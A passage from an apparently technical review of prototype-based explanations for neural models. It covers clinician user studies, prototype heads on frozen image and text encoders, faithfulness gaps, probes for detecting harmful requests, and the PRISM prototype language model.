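Participants' confidence rose slightly when explanations were added, but their trust in the model didn't. Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether people followed the model when it was more accurate than their own unaided estimate and ignored it when it was less accurate. They did so 65.8% of the time with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying it.

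*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper about explaining models for tabular data, argues that prototypes should help because people naturally reason by similarity. That may be true in general, but sonographers usually measure a fetus to determine its age. One participant complained that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations didn't match how these clinicians work, and that the unfamiliar format may have taken extra effort to understand.

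Other kinds of explanation have had similarly mixed effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of whether explanations affect clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two.

### What carries over to frozen encoders

Some of these findings should also apply to heads on frozen encoders because they depend on what the user sees. Whether or not the encoder was trained with the head, a rectangle that includes too much is just as misleading, and users can follow a prediction without looking at the exemplars.

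The similarity judgments are less likely to carry over to frozen encoders. People accepted about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches when it used a trained ResNet-18, but a frozen DINOv3 groups patches differently, and an adapter could change the groups again. The favorable results for ProtoS-ViT and ProtoSSL suggest that people can find prototypes on frozen encoders consistent and convincing. Neither study tested whether such prototypes help people predict a model's answers, catch its mistakes or make better decisions.

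An experiment could test whether the explanations help by showing one group only the head's predictions, a second group the predictions with the training examples the head matched, and a third group the predictions with random training examples of the predicted class. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit would come from seeing examples of the class, not from knowing which ones the head had matched. The test should include many wrong predictions, because otherwise a user who always agrees with an accurate model will appear to understand it.

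## Do prototype heads work on language models?

Prototype heads can classify text from the output of a frozen language model, though less accurately than a plain linear layer. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) gave both the same vectors from the frozen model, and the prototype head scored one to seven percentage points lower in every comparison.

Text also changes what a prototype can stand for. A language model splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one, called a hidden state. Researchers can compare prototypes with the vector for a whole sentence, a shorter span, or one token. An exemplar sentence doesn't show which of its words matter, whereas an image patch has a location. Hidden states are even harder to interpret because, in GPT-type models, each one draws on all the earlier tokens. For example,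 the state at "of" in "aims to build a sense of" describes the whole phrase.

### Sentences as prototypes

Fanconi and colleagues used four frozen encoders that each turn a sentence into one vector, and gave each class ten prototypes. In the second half of training, they regularly projected the prototypes onto training sentences. At the end, they held the prototypes fixed and trained only the final weights, which couldn't be negative.

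A sentence vector contains information for many purposes, and most of it is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive. The head therefore learns a weight wᵢ for each coordinate of the vector:

similarity(u, p) = Σ wᵢuᵢpᵢ / (√Σ wᵢuᵢ² × √Σ wᵢpᵢ²)

For example, (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their weighted similarity is 1 if the first coordinate has a weight of 0. The weighting is equivalent to multiplying each coordinate by √wᵢ before taking the ordinary cosine, so the weights are a very small linear adapter. They raised accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons, with the largest gain on news topics with BERT, from 79% to about 86%. The encoder's vectors already contained the missing information, but unweighted cosine similarity didn't pick it up. The wing bar, which accounted for very little of the variance, was a similar case.

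The table compares the weighted head with a plain linear layer. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Film reviews, linear | Film reviews, prototypes | News topics, linear | News topics, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.1 | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| GPT-2 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 87.3 |
| MPNet | 85.1 | 79.6 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 87.5 |

MPNet's published linear score on film reviews is identical to BERT's, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake. The overall pattern isn't surprising, because a head that adds up cosines with a single vector is no more flexible than a linear layer, and projection and the non-negative weights restrict this one further. This head also has no separate tokens to choose from, unlike the heads that beat linear probes on images and sound.

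To show which words matter, Fanconi and colleagues delete tokens from the input one at a time, each time removing the one that lowers the similarity most. They stop after ten deletions and highlight the smallest set of words that accounts for 75% of the total drop. They do the same with the exemplar, so its highlighted words can change with the input. One exemplar, which begins "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted", was the top match both for a review that called a film sleep-inducing and for one that complained about a clumsy last scene.

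Deleting the highlighted words from film reviews lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 points on average, compared with 19.1 points for an older network that selects its own words. Keeping only the highlighted words lowered it by 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the older network. The words clearly affect the head's predictions, but the comparison favors the new method because it chooses words by deleting them and is then scored by deleting them. The number of highlighted words also varies, and ten words would be about half of the "Plodding" review.

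### Spans as prototypes

A sentence can praise a film's visuals and criticize its plot, and a single vector mixes the two. Wei and Zhu (2025), in *ProtoLens*, therefore match each prototype with a span of the text:

1. Cut the text into short runs of words and encode each run separately.
2. Compare every run with the prototype, and fit a mixture of bell curves to the similarities along the text. The center and width of the heaviest curve define the span.
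3. Encode this span by itself and compare it with the prototype.
4. Feed the similarities for all prototypes into a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier.

ProtoLens encodes each span on its own, so the rest of the text can affect which span the method selects but not the span's vector. This avoids the problem of image patches whose tokens contain information from elsewhere in the picture. However, the vector can miss important context, such as the "not" in "not worth watching" when the span is only "worth watching". The method also returns a span for every prototype, even when the text contains nothing relevant, so users have to check the similarity score.

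ProtoLens was more accurate than an MPNet classifier on all seven datasets. The gain ranged from 0.2 points on hotel reviews to 5.7 points on IMDB film reviews, where ProtoLens scored 90.3%. However, a simple word-count classifier also beat MPNet on IMDB, by 87.7% to 84.6%, so the MPNet baseline was probably weak there. Wei and Zhu describe the embeddings in ProtoLens as pretrained, but the learning rates they tried are typical of fine-tuning, so the encoder may not have stayed frozen. The scores are therefore poor evidence about MPNet's original representation.

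During training, ProtoLens pulls each prototype toward the average of three nearby training sentences. Without this step, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the five datasets tested, so keeping prototypes close to real text doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But even a fully aligned prototype equals the average of three sentences rather than any single training sentence.

### Imitating a large language model

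*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, a separate classifier that learns to reproduce a large language model's answers. The large model doesn't change, but ProtoSurE uses its own text encoder rather than the large model's hidden states. It compares each sentence of the input with its prototypes and adds up the resulting class scores. To guide the encoder's attention, it also uses estimates of how much each word influenced the large model.

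ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the large model 89.6% of the time, averaged over four models and four datasets. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy against the true labels, and two classifiers can agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 95% of two-class reviews and they make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of them. Comparing ProtoSurE with a plain classifier trained on the same answers would show how much of the agreement depends on prototypes, but it was mainly compared with methods that score the importance of words.

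Some results suggest that the agreement depends little on how the large model works inside. When Wei and colleagues swapped ProtoSurE's encoder for four others, average agreement stayed between 88.8% and 89.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the word-influence estimates raised agreement by only 0.8 points.

A deletion test gives better evidence that ProtoSurE finds the sentences that influence a model. Across three large models, deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.192 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.138 for the best alternative. With GPT-4o-mini the drop was 0.005, though the alternatives did no better. Even when the test succeeds, it shows only that a sentence influenced the model, not that the model compared it with anything like ProtoSurE's prototypes.

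### When the displayed text isn't what the head used

A text prototype head can also give an explanation that doesn't match its computation. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined three earlier designs, ProtoTEx, proto-lm and ProtoPatient, and found two places where this happens.

The first is the choice of which prototypes to show. ProtoTEx and proto-lm show the prototypes closest to the input, but the class score also depends on the final weights. ProtoLens displays its weights, and one of its examples illustrates the difference. A prototype about entertaining films had a similarity of 0.708 and a weight of 0.985, so it contributed 0.70 to the score. One about humor had a similarity of 0.549 and a weight of 0.247, so it contributed 0.14. Judged by similarity alone, humor looks more than three quarters as important as entertainment,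 but it contributed only a fifth as much.

The second is the text shown to represent a prototype. None of the three designs projects its prototypes onto training examples, so users see the nearest training text, whose vector isn't used in the computation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between prototype and text in ProtoTEx and proto-lm on two datasets, and it was never zero.

Koulogeorge and colleagues' repair, Faithful Alignment, ranks prototypes by similarity times weight, allows no negative weights, and projects each prototype onto a training example. They know of no way to measure whether exemplars are faithful, so they justify the repair by how it is built and measure only its effect on accuracy. Averaged over tasks and language models (most of the models were fine-tuned), accuracy rose by 0.7 points for proto-lm and 0.6 for ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.9 for ProtoTEx.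 The largest drop was from 77.6% to 63.1%, for ProtoTEx with BART-large on a small test of whether one sentence implies another. They suspect that ProtoTEx loses accuracy because its prototypes don't belong to fixed classes, so projection can move one onto an example of the wrong class.

Another possible problem with ProtoTEx is that its final layer, as Koulogeorge and colleagues describe it, receives distances instead of similarities. A prototype with a positive weight then adds more to a class score the farther it is from the input. Ranking prototypes by contribution would be faithful to that computation, but it could show users the texts least similar to their input.

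The head by Fanconi and colleagues already avoids both gaps because it projects its prototypes and chooses them by their effect on the prediction. ProtoLens and ProtoSurE have the second gap because their prototypes are averages or freely trained vectors.

### What the nearest example leaves out

Even if an explanation is faithful and correctly names the nearest training example, other classifiers trained on the same frozen vectors may rely on something else. Zhou and Srikumar studied this with METAPROBE, their model for predicting classifiers' decisions from the geometry of the vectors.

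METAPROBE first groups the training examples into single-label clusters that flat boundaries can separate. For a new example, it measures the distance to each cluster. It also adds the example to a cluster on a trial basis and recalculates the boundary between that cluster and its neighbors. If the boundary moves a lot, the classifiers tend not to give the example that cluster's label, even when the cluster is close. In the trained model, this boundary movement had the largest weight (−12.2). Distance to a cluster's center had a weight of 5.7, and the average spread within a cluster had a weight near zero.

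Zhou and Srikumar trained METAPROBE on five datasets with two versions of RoBERTa, then applied it to five other datasets with two other encoders. It was more accurate than a nearest-neighbor probe in nine of the ten dataset-encoder pairs, although the nearest-neighbor probe used each dataset's own training examples. A linear probe trained separately for each pair was more accurate than METAPROBE in seven of the ten.

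How much distance matters depends on the task. For recognizing scientific terms with ELMo, accuracy fell by 8.6 points without the distance features and by 0.4 without the trial-merging ones. For relations between nouns with DistilBERT, the drops were 1.7 and 8.4 points. In both tasks, a head that uses only the nearest prototype ignores part of the geometry that classifiers use. However, the evidence is partly circular, because calculating the boundary between two clusters means fitting a small linear classifier, and it isn't surprising that the result helps predict what other classifiers do.

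### Recognizing harmful requests

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses prototypes to detect harmful requests from a model's hidden states. The method clusters known harmful and benign requests separately, then classifies a new request by its cosine distance to the nearest prototype of each kind. But it first fine-tunes the encoder on safety labels to push the two kinds apart, so it isn't a probe of the original model.

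Linear probes are the more established approach. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on base models to separate harmful from benign requests worked about as well on later versions of those models, although the direction that separates the two had rotated by up to 35°. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which mainly uses the last token's state in the last layer, argues that such detectors fail to generalize.

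These false-alarm rates can't serve as a baseline for the prototype method because the two approaches use different hidden states. A fair comparison would use the same frozen states for both. A head with one prototype per class is itself a linear probe, so it could raise the same false alarms. Several prototypes per class might help if harmful requests form separate groups, such as weapons and fraud.

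Exemplars might also help people understand false alarms. If a question about how to kill a frozen computer process matched a request about violence, a reviewer could guess that the verb caused the match. Replacing "kill" with "stop" and recomputing the similarity would test that guess.

### Prototypes built into the language model

In Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Prototype Language Models*, prototypes are part of the language model itself. Their model, PRISM, has the usual transformer layers, but it splits the final hidden state z at each position into prototypes and a remainder r:

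z = r + Σ aᵢpᵢ

The activation aᵢ is the cosine between z and the prototype pᵢ. Only the 16 or 32 prototypes with the highest positive cosines take part, depending on the version. An ordinary language model multiplies z by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. In PRISM, this product splits into one part per prototype:

Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Each prototype thus always supports the same next tokens, though with varying strength. One prototype in the largest PRISM model responds to phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and supports "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". A prototype's exemplars are training passages that often share the next word rather than a subject.

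Ley and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. When trained on one collection of web text, the largest PRISM model matched an ordinary model with the same training, averaging 49.0% against 48.9% on seven benchmarks. When trained on another collection, it scored 47.3% against 49.7%, and it needed 50 billion training tokens to reach the score that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion.

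The prototypes also affect what the model writes, which a prototype head attached as a probe cannot do. Ley and colleagues used keywords to find 86 prototypes (of 16,384) associated with sexual content, and suppressed their contributions. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the text stayed the same.

None of this shows that an ordinary language model contains similar prototypes. PRISM's training includes two clustering losses, which pull each prototype toward a hidden state and each hidden state toward a prototype. As in ProtoPNet, these losses update the model's own layers as well as the prototypes, so the transformer learns to produce states that fit its prototypes.

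Ley and colleagues tested the effect of these losses by training small models on simple children's stories, with and without them. Adding the losses raised the average cosine between a prototype and its closest hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99 but barely changed the prediction error (from 1.244 to 1.251). Two models can therefore predict text almost equally well even when only one has prototypes close to real examples.

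They also added prototypes to an ordinary model that had already been trained. They froze its transformer layers and trained the prototypes, the output matrix W and, in one version, a small adapter.

| Model | Prediction error | Prototype to closest state | State to closest prototype | Support through prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | 1.227 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 68% |
| Ordinary, frozen, with adapter | 1.248 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 67% |
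| PRISM from the start | 1.251 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 94% |

The third and fourth columns are average cosines, and the last is the share of support for the correct next token that comes through prototypes. On the frozen model, even the best exemplar for a typical prototype is a poor match, since a cosine of 0.36 corresponds to an angle of about 69°. For PRISM, the angle is about 9°.

An ordinary model's hidden states could still form clusters despite the low cosines. If each prototype were a copy of a real hidden state, the third column would be 1 by definition, even on a frozen model. Ley and colleagues started their prototypes from random vectors and also trained them to reconstruct the hidden states and predict the next token. This training can pull the prototypes away from real examples. The fourth column is more informative, because copying 1,024 states wouldn't place all the other states near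 a prototype. Clustering the frozen states and starting the prototypes at the cluster centers would show how much of the gap comes from the training procedure.
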